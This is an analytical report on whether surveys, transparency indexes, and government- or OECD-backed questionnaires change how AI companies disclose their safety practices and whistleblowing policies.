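A company can also benefit from not answering if the honest answer is embarrassing. OpenAI's answers about late outside testing and about notifying the authorities match two of the institute's recommendations to it. A company that left those questions blank gave the reviewers less to criticise, and journalists and opposing lawyers less to quote. Leaving the whistleblowing questions blank has no such advantage, because a blank scores zero, the same as the worst possible answer.

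Companies can also answer only part of the survey. The participation indicator records only whether a company submitted a response, so Z.ai gets credit even though it skipped the whistleblowing section, which makes up almost half the survey. A company with something to hide may therefore lose least by answering only the easy questions.

### Why did two companies publish their whistleblowing policies?

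Whistleblowing policies offer a test of whether the survey changes anything, because the institute has pressed companies to publish them and anyone can see whether they have. By the summer of 2026, two of the nine had done so:

| Company | Public policy? | Main basis for the quality score | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on breaches of its safety framework | Published policy | 5.7 |
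| Google DeepMind | No | Survey answers | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | Public harassment policy and survey answers | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Winter 2025 survey answers | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | Public statement that it has a policy | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | Nothing found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | Nothing found | 0.0 |

OpenAI published its policy first, and a scandal is the best explanation. The Information recounts that OpenAI was criticised in May 2024 for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a non-profit that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies, says OpenAI published its policy after those revelations. The file name of an early copy suggests a date of October 2024, so the policy was probably public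 before the institute released its first index late that year.

OpenAI (2026) posted a revised version on 12 January 2026, after California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to those who use it. OpenAI told the institute that it provides updates within 30 days. The law may well explain some of the revision, but it can't explain the original publication.

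In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* announced a campaign, launched at an event on Capitol Hill, to make AI developers publish their complete whistleblowing policies, including who is protected, what they can report, how the company investigates and when staff can go to outsiders. Five of the campaign's six target companies had published nothing, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a post announcing the campaign on the forum LessWrong. More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

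Anthropic had not yet published its whistleblowing policy when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* discussed it in the second half of 2025. The policy was public by the time Anthropic answered the 2026 survey. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, four of the six companies it targeted had still not published theirs at that point.

The campaign is probably the best single explanation. It asked Anthropic by name to take this step, and Transformer reports that the group also lobbied companies privately. The whistleblowing provisions of SB 53 that the institute lists require companies to protect whistleblowers and provide a reporting channel, but not to publish their policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, since it lists putting the policy on a website as an example of a healthy risk culture. But Google DeepMind and Mistral also signed the code,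 xAI signed its safety chapter, and none of the three has published a policy.

The index deserves some of the credit, because the campaign used its findings. *Call on AI Companies* cited the index as evidence that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had no public policies, and noted that the institute was also calling for publication. An index can document a gap that a more focused group then spends months pressing companies to close. This may be a more realistic route to influence than a company reading its grade and deciding to do better.

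Still, four of the five companies that had not published in July 2025 resisted the same campaign. Anthropic was already the highest-graded company and had publicly endorsed SB 53, so it may have needed less persuading. Anthropic credits neither the campaign nor the index in its survey answer. It says the latest update expands the reporting channels and aligns the policy with the new version of its safety framework. It also mentions a broader internal policy covering breaches of the law and company rules, but the document it published covers only breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic has therefore only partly met the campaign's demand for complete policies.

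The evidence of the law's influence is clearer at Meta. The company told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report, anonymously if they wish, any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, so Meta presumably had the statute in mind, though other factors may also have influenced it.

No company's decision to publish can be traced to the survey. The survey may even slightly weaken the incentive to publish, since Google DeepMind scored almost as well for a policy outsiders can't read as Anthropic did for a public one. However, Google DeepMind presumably lost marks on the separate indicator for publication.

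### What the answers can't show

When a company publishes its policy, outsiders can check its survey answers against the text and criticise the policy itself. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* defines the people it covers as employees, agents, interns, the extended workforce and others providing services to the company. That definition omits former employees, as did OpenAI's survey answer. Transformer complained that the policy lacks detail on specific protections, and that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Google DeepMind got full marks for the range of people it protects, but it has no public policy to compare with its answers.

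The format of the questions makes it easy for companies to give flattering answers. The institute asked about the independence of whistleblowing investigations and offered three options in ascending order of independence. All three companies that answered chose the most independent. They may all be telling the truth, but it was easy to see which option would score best.

A company's multiple-choice answer can also conflict with its own comment. The institute asked whether companies had released the same version of their model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind answered that it had made further changes and described them all in the model's documentation. But in its comment, it said that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out some "very minor" fine-tuning. It considered an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, its last new flagship under its safety framework, and had published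 a fuller report on that one.

The institute then printed the same answer, including its mention of Gemini, in OpenAI's column, so readers can't tell what OpenAI said. Another error concerns Google DeepMind, which reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while the reviewers' grading sheet describes implementation as still in progress. The form also names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the companies' frontier models, although the companies answered about newer ones. These errors are small, but a second person checking the answers against the companies' documents would probably have caught them.

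Z.ai reported having all five emergency measures on the institute's list, including a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The institute counts "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths. Z.ai may have all five measures, but the institute seems to have relied on the company's word, and it can penalise a false answer only by lowering the company's grade.

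Meta's respectable score of 4.7 for its policy does not reflect how the company enforced the non-disparagement agreement that reviewers criticised. The institute learned from the press that Meta had taken Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, to arbitration and obtained a ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She could have to pay $50,000 for each breach.

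Better evidence would include how many reports a company receives, how many are anonymous, how long investigations take and how often people complain of retaliation. All nine companies scored zero for tracking these results. The institute notes that Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants AI companies to do the same after they publish their policies. Its ratings cover only transparency, and it warns that a published policy might still be ineffective.

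## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose, not on whether the practices they describe are good. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, on which companies build other products. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023 with the stated aim of encouraging developers to share more (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). Disclosure should be the easiest thing for a company to change, so if public grading can't improve it, grading is unlikely to improve anything harder.

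### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

The researchers mark each company's flagship model on 100 indicators. Each is worth one point, so a company's score is the number it satisfies. The 2025 edition divides them into three groups:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, such as training data, the pay of people who produce that data, computing power and energy.
- Model (30) covers the model's design and release, including tests of its capabilities and risks.
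- Downstream (36) covers how people use it, the company's usage policies, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Every indicator counts the same, so disclosing how much water a company used in training raises its score as much as publishing the results of its risk tests. Most of the indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Two researchers mark each indicator independently and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 marks. Each company then sees its marks and can contest them or supply more information before publication. The team publishes the disclosures behind the scores, so an outsider can trace a change in a company's score to a particular indicator. The Future of Life Institute's confidential grades don't allow this.

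The early scoring was generous. The researchers usually rounded half-points up, and they gave companies credit for saying openly that they did not share something.

### New disclosures in 2024

For the first edition, the team searched for public information on ten companies and scored them on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the same indicators but asked 19 companies to report on themselves. Fourteen did, and their average score was 58.

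*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that these companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The new information earned each company an average of 14.2 points, because some of it fell short of the standard for a point. No other AI index has such clear evidence of a direct effect. The companies released the information within a few months, in response to questions asked for the index, and often in a document that would not otherwise exist. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models for the first time.

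The 21-point rise in the average is a less reliable measure of the effect. About 14 points came from new information, and the other seven probably reflect a mix of different companies, newer models and public information that the researchers missed in 2023. A later experiment suggests that they could have missed quite a lot. In 2025 the team had an AI agent search for information on six companies alongside its human researchers. For the average company, the agent found relevant material that the humans had overlooked on 13 indicators, though it missed material they had found on eight.

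Three companies offer a cleaner comparison, because the team assessed the same model both times. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. OpenAI gained its point by explaining that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-written text, which implied that OpenAI could not detect text from GPT-4. The disclosure was useful to the public but did not make the model safer.

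Asking companies for a report seems to have done more to make them open than publishing poor scores in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues compared companies that already had a score with newcomers, following an earlier audit of facial recognition. In that audit, three companies that researchers had criticised for uneven accuracy across demographic groups improved considerably within a year, while two systems new to the audit still had large disparities. In the transparency index, by contrast, the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only one point below the eight companies with an earlier score. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the newcomers could read the indicators in advance.

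Some developers also told the index team that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. This is one of the few documented cases of an audience with leverage over AI companies using an index.

Companies tended to disclose what was easiest. Twelve of the 14 companies described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five met the indicator for evaluating unintentional harm and only four met the one for intentional harm. The score for data labour, meaning the work of people who label or write training data, rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because several companies said they used no outside workers. The score among the other companies was 36 per cent.

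Companies faced obstacles to disclosure besides reluctance. Some didn't have the information, and others would have had to get it from a cloud provider or a customer. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before they disclosed anything.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The third edition, published in December 2025, gave an average score of 40.69. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the fall in the average from 58 to 40 as a decline in disclosure about foundation models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly added that the criteria had changed. The set of companies scored had also changed, which accounts for most of the fall.

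The table covers the nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Some of the earlier scores are calculated from the published year-to-year changes.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 | Wrote its own 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | -9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | -5 | No |
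| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | -6 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | -2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | -14 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | -29 | Yes |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | -37 | No |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 | |

These nine companies lost about six points on average, which accounts for roughly a third of the 17-point fall in the headline figure. The rest came from companies entering and leaving the index. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The index had never scored these four before, so their low scores are not evidence that they became less transparent.

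Changes to the indicators may explain some of the remaining six points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Companies could once get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but they now have to list the capabilities they specifically worked on after a model's initial training. A company that says outsiders can reproduce its tests has to publish the code and prompts.

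Some indicators became easier to satisfy. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and they can earn a point for missing information by naming the supplier that holds it. IBM and Writer also raised their scores considerably, which shows that the new standards were achievable.

The best evidence of a real decline is that companies withheld information they used to give. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its new model. It also stopped reporting carbon emissions, which it had first disclosed a year earlier, and wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability and carbon-offset programmes. The company Writer continued to disclose its computation, energy use and emissions.

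AI21 Labs' reversal matters because the company still outscored Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. It had given the index's researchers real information, but only about one model. When the company released another, the researchers had to ask again, and it could refuse.

Other companies also disclosed less:

- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but no longer named one. It had also described how it enforced its usage policies, with warnings, suspensions and bans, whereas the system card for its o3 model said little about this.
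- Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips to train Llama 2. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number. It also published no technical report for Llama 4.
- Mistral had offered a model with downloadable weights as its flagship in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

Some of these changes are more serious than others. Microsoft's role at OpenAI was already well known, and Mistral changed what it released as well as what it disclosed. The missing report on Llama 4 matters more, because much of what outsiders know about a model comes from such documents. Meta later published the detailed safety report on Muse Spark, too late for this edition.

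Wan and colleagues link the reversals to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, since a training method that researchers once published for credit may now be very valuable to a competitor.

Disclosure improved in at least one new area in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model's weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The two studies cover different companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

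### Who took part

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation fell from 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. The team contacted 23 companies in 2025 and seven agreed to write reports. All seven companies had also done so the year before. The rate fell partly because the team contacted more companies, but the number of reports also halved.

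The researchers then chose six companies that had not submitted reports (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and wrote the reports themselves from public information. Anthropic engaged extensively with the team after receiving its draft scores, so it is hard to tell whether the company put in more or less effort than before.

The other ten companies got no score. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined to take part. Stability AI did not reply, and nor did Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, which answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in both 2025 and 2026. By not taking part, these companies avoided being graded. Microsoft had reported on itself in 2024 but was missing from the 2025 table. Anthropic did not write a report either, but the team scored it because they considered it too important to leave out.

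The researchers could fix this weakness by scoring every major developer from public information, whether or not it cooperates. The time required is an obstacle, since the 2025 edition took a year to produce. Better AI agents might speed up the searches, although people still had to check which of the agent's findings were relevant.

Of the companies that declined, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. That argument is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

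### Does taking part make a company more open?

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that did not. Writing a report itself accounts for part of this gap, because a company can disclose information that no outsider could find. On more than half of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored points.

Companies can also raise their scores by contesting them. During the 2025 response period, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of the gains came from new information and some from better explanations of material already published, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the public learned anything new.

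However, open companies are also more likely to take part. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a model's weights, its terms of use or a log of changes. Writing a report should make little difference to these, because the researchers could find the evidence themselves. Companies with their own reports still scored 4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others. Those that took part were therefore probably already more open, though the difference is much smaller than in the overall scores.

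The three business-focused companies at the top also account for much of the gap. The other companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5. Anthropic scored 46 without writing a report, higher than Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote one.

A stronger test would follow companies that stop reporting. Of the nine in the table, only Anthropic and Mistral did so. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37, while changes among the seven that continued ranged from a loss of 29 to a gain of 31. Two companies are too few to support a conclusion, and Mistral's score also fell because it switched to a closed model.

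Interviews could help settle the matter. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which grades technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. The transparency index needs a similar study, in which someone outside the team asks companies why they disclosed some things and withheld others.

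### IBM and the companies in the middle

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it, and to give outsiders such as auditors access to it. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run.

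The index clearly influenced the form of IBM's disclosures. In 2025 the team gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM answer follows the format. This reactivity is benign if the contents are true, because IBM also supplied the substance. IBM may still have disclosed the information mainly for commercial reasons. It markets Granite to businesses as a model they can trust, and a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the data and the tests. IBM can use a high score when selling to these businesses.

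Stanford's AI institute and the centre that houses the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, though the team says these did not affect the results. One of the lead researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Google's score of 41 gives little sign of favouritism, and readers who suspect that IBM was favoured can check the published answers.

IBM's example shows what a willing company can disclose, but it is less informative about the developers that cause the most concern, because Granite 3 8B is a small model. The companies that disclosed least about computing power probably had the models that used the most.

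The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced AI. All five were in or near the middle of the index: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31). Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to reach the top.

The scores over three years offer some support. In 2023 these five companies scored between 12 and 54, a spread of 42 points, which narrowed to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon, which scored lowest in 2023, gained 29 points by the next edition, a gain consistent with embarrassment at coming last. Meta, which scored highest in 2023, lost almost half of its 2024 points by 2025 without any obvious penalty. The five companies averaged 38 in 2023, about 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025, though the change in indicators makes the last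 comparison rough.

But companies could end up in the middle of the ranking without paying any attention to it. Large developers have the staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn downstream points. They also have strong reasons to withhold upstream information, because disclosing training data can expose them to copyright claims and details of computing power may help competitors. Google told the team that combining the amount of computing power with other facts about a model could reveal its approach. The forum's members did considerably worse than other companies on upstream indicators and slightly better on downstream ones, which is what these incentives would produce.

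The desire to avoid last place explains Amazon's rise better than it explains the 2025 results. A company can't easily aim for the middle, because it doesn't know what the others will score. xAI, a prominent developer outside the forum, tied for last place with a score of 14, so the fear of a low ranking doesn't motivate every company. Legal and commercial incentives are probably the main reason the forum's members cluster in the middle, with reputation adding some pressure on those near the bottom.

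If large companies do care mainly about avoiding last place, adding weaker companies to an index could reduce the pressure on the large ones. Meta scored 31 in 2025 and ranked ninth out of 13. The same score would have put it last in the 2024 edition, where the lowest score was 33. A published minimum standard would avoid this problem, because a company below it would fail however badly its competitors did.

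### Influence on legislation

The index may have had a more lasting influence on lawmakers than on companies. Wan and colleagues say the 2023 edition was incorporated into major policy efforts, including the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is the team's own account, and they don't identify which provisions would have been different without the index. The overlap in people is easier to establish, since Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

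Regulation now influences the index too. The team aligned its 2025 indicators on training data with the template the EU requires developers to use for public summaries of that data. Wan and colleagues expect this legal duty to raise scores from 2026 onwards, and the EU can impose penalties from August of that year. They believe the EU's code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed in the 2025 edition.

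The index is meant to be annual, but a 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when Exame was still reporting on the 2025 results. If the scores for training data rise in the next edition, that will be weak evidence that grading works, because the companies will also have been facing fines.

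## Questionnaires backed by governments and investors

The Future of Life Institute and the Stanford-led team behind the transparency index have little power over the companies they question, whereas a government can pass laws and shareholders can vote against a board. Companies may therefore answer more readily when a government or a group of investors sends the questions, even if answering is voluntary.

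### The UK's request before the Bletchley summit

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened on 1 November. No law required them to reply. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October, within eight weeks of the request. Inflection AI, an American start-up, joined them late. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a post from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of companies asked at seven, which would mean that all of them replied.

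The government chose whom to ask, though. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Mistral and xAI as participants in a summit session on testing, but neither is among the seven companies whose policies appear in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). If the government never asked them, they didn't refuse, and the perfect response rate covers only the companies it selected.

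The summit probably contributed a lot to this result. It set a firm deadline, and a company that turned up without a policy would have stood out in front of several governments and its main competitors. The UK was also setting up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, which gave developers a reason to stay on good terms with it. A routine annual questionnaire has few of these advantages.

The government had asked about nine areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, monitoring for misuse and controls on training data. On the day the companies published their answers, it released a paper recommending 42 non-binding practices in these areas.

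In a review from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues compared six of the answers with the 42 practices. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84.

| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Collecting and auditing training data |
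| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy on scaling up capabilities |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | No published policy on scaling up capabilities |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights and preventing misuse |

These percentages look more precise than they are. A company that might have met every practice, but none for certain, would score 50 per cent, so even Anthropic's 82 per cent could include quite a few doubtful answers. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is about one point out of 84. The companies may also not have seen the 42 practices when they wrote their answers. Anthropic lost points on training data because it apparently thought the government was asking only about data from its users.

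The largest gap was in what the government called responsible capability scaling, roughly what a safety framework covers. Only Anthropic had published such a policy, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs were on the way. Given a few weeks' notice, companies described their existing practices and plans, but those without this policy, the most important document, did not finish it in time.

None of the six companies met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess training data and preparing for serious misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

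Nate Soares, who wrote most of the MIRI post, would have failed all six companies, but he ranked them in much the same order, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Amazon and Meta at the bottom. He was harsher because he asked whether the policies were adequate to the danger, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues asked whether the answers matched the government's practices. Soares also favours an indefinite pause on work towards smarter-than-human AI. The similar rankings suggest that even rather vague documents contain enough information to separate the best companies from the worst.

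The middle of the ranking was less certain. Soares first put Microsoft above Google DeepMind, but changed his mind when Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely, argued that Google DeepMind's answers were equal or better in all nine areas. Gray pointed out that Microsoft never mentioned biological weapons or any other catastrophe. He also complained that there is little to evaluate unless a company disputes the questions or gives an obviously bad answer. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and it is hard to say whether the difference matters.

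Meta disputed the questions, according to Gray, and it came last in both reviews. It believed in releasing model weights, which conflicts with several of the security and misuse practices. A company that disagreed just as much but wrote blander answers might have scored better. This problem with grading companies only on what they write is why Soares wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each developer was creating.

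The British request clearly improved disclosure, one of the four levels of change. A minister told the UK Parliament that publication formalised the companies' positions and opened them to public scrutiny. That scrutiny followed within days. But there is no good evidence that any company changed its practice because of the request, and the government could not check whether the answers were true.

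### The G7's reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, for help with monitoring, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code.

The first version had 39 questions. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe its seven sections:

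- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and keeps information secure
- what it publishes about its AI systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels AI-generated content
- what it invests in safety research
- how it promotes wider human interests

Organisations chose how much to write. Anthropic's first report was 10 pages long, Amazon's 23, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Length is a poor guide to openness, because some companies answered by linking to documents they had already published. Linking saves work, but a linked page can change or disappear, which makes it harder to compare a company's practices from one year to the next.

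The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in spring 2025. Six more followed by the end of that year, including Amazon's in October. The second round used a shorter, more structured questionnaire, and the OECD had published 35 reports from it by late November 2026. Participation has grown, but the participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, so the total is a poor guide to whether the developers of the most powerful models take part.

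The next table compares the larger developers' record on the framework with their answers to the British request and the Future of Life Institute's survey.

| Company | UK request, 2023 | OECD report, 2025 | OECD report, 2026 | Institute's survey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not surveyed |
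| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Not surveyed |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Not among the seven | No | No | No |
| xAI | Not among the seven | No | No | No |

Google's entry for 2026 is uncertain because the OECD's list includes an American organisation whose name is missing.

Government backing doesn't seem to have made these companies more willing to answer. Of the six Western developers the institute graded in 2026, four answered its survey, but at most three reported to the OECD that year. Meta answered the survey from the institute, a campaigning non-profit that later gave it a D+, but sent nothing to the OECD framework, which has G7 support and awards no grades.

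Meta must have been familiar with the framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Meta and Mistral among the 17 organisations that helped to shape it. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of those 17 submitted a report in the first round.

One possible explanation is that companies face fewer consequences for not reporting to the OECD. The Future of Life Institute grades companies even if they don't respond, and in 2023 a missing policy would have been conspicuous a few days before the summit. The OECD lists the organisations that reported, so readers have to know which ones are missing. Nobody scores the absent companies or publicly asks them to explain why they didn't report.

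### Pledges and repeat reports

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named the organisations that had pledged to complete the new version. Comparing that list with the reports published since gives a small test of whether organisations keep a voluntary pledge that requires only completing a questionnaire. Of the 55 organisations legible on the list, about 20 had a 2026 report on the OECD's website by late November. Amazon and Mistral had pledged but had not reported. Anthropic reported without appearing on the list.

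The other organisations may still submit the reports they pledged, since the OECD accepts them at any time, but it had asked for them by 1 September to count towards its next review. Answering 39 questions, or even a shorter set, would be a real burden for some of the pledgers, which are small firms, but not for Amazon.

Repeat reporting was better. Counting Google, 16 of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again. Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, which also withdrew figures it had once given to the transparency index, were among the nine that did not. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations must report at least every 12 months, and the OECD may remove those that don't from the page displaying participants' names and logos. Removal would hardly punish a company as well known as Amazon. The EU, by comparison, can fine a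 developer of general-purpose AI that ignores a formal request for information.

### Does anyone check the answers?

The OECD checks that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not check whether the answers are true, but organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

The rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report or knowingly supplies false information. On paper, this is stronger than the Future of Life Institute's rules. But OECD staff don't verify the reports, so someone else would have to discover the problem first, and many answers are too general to contradict.

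Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 first-round reports and found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how. Developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, even though they had more staff to write the answers.

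The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one described its ethics committee and the other its tests for dangerous capabilities.

Bogen and colleagues are still fairly positive about the framework, and they recommend giving organisations examples of good answers and stating which parts an outsider has audited. Their review discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one author had since taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services. Most of the evidence in the review is unflattering to the companies, though a reader might suspect that these ties made it more generous to them.

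In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its own analysis of 20 reports. According to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to have more advanced ways of evaluating risk and to pay more attention to risks to society. Developers of very capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, whereas those that sell to businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Few companies had adopted technical tools such as watermarks for AI-generated content, though most told users when they were dealing with AI.

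This is a useful description of what companies claim. The OECD (2025) went further in announcing the analysis, saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". Voluntary, unverified reports can't establish that. The organisations that chose to report are probably better than average, and each had an obvious interest in describing its work favourably.

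### What companies got out of reporting

Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In most cases they spoke to the people who had written the answers. Some companies wanted to impress international bodies, or to show national regulators that they were ready for future rules and perhaps influence those rules. Others wrote for business customers who needed information about a supplier. Some hoped to improve their public reputation.

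The most interesting benefit was internal, as many interviewees said that writing the report had made departments talk to each other. The OECD's summary also mentions clearer roles among technical, legal and executive teams. Required disclosure can help a company's own safety staff in a similar way, and these internal changes could improve practice even if no outsider reads the report. However, some companies answered mainly by rearranging material they had already published, and they presumably learned less from the exercise. Neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues identify a safety practice that a particular company changed because it had to answer a question.

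Regulation may explain some of what companies reported. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies emphasised EU legislation in their answers as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that had already prepared documents for the EU could reuse them for the OECD with little extra work, in which case its voluntary report would be a by-product of the law.

Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, some attendees objected, and the researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part. According to the OECD's summary, a ranking could also penalise honesty. Meta's result in the British exercise suggests that this worry has some basis. But the objection is also convenient for companies with weak practices, and without some comparison a company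 gains little from being better than its competitors.

The absence of grades seems to attract some companies. Microsoft and Cohere both declined to report to the 2025 transparency index, which would have scored them, but Microsoft has reported to the OECD twice and Cohere once. Grades can't be the whole explanation, because IBM earned the index's highest score but isn't on the OECD's list in either year. Companies seem to choose the questionnaires that suit them, and the sender's authority is only one consideration.

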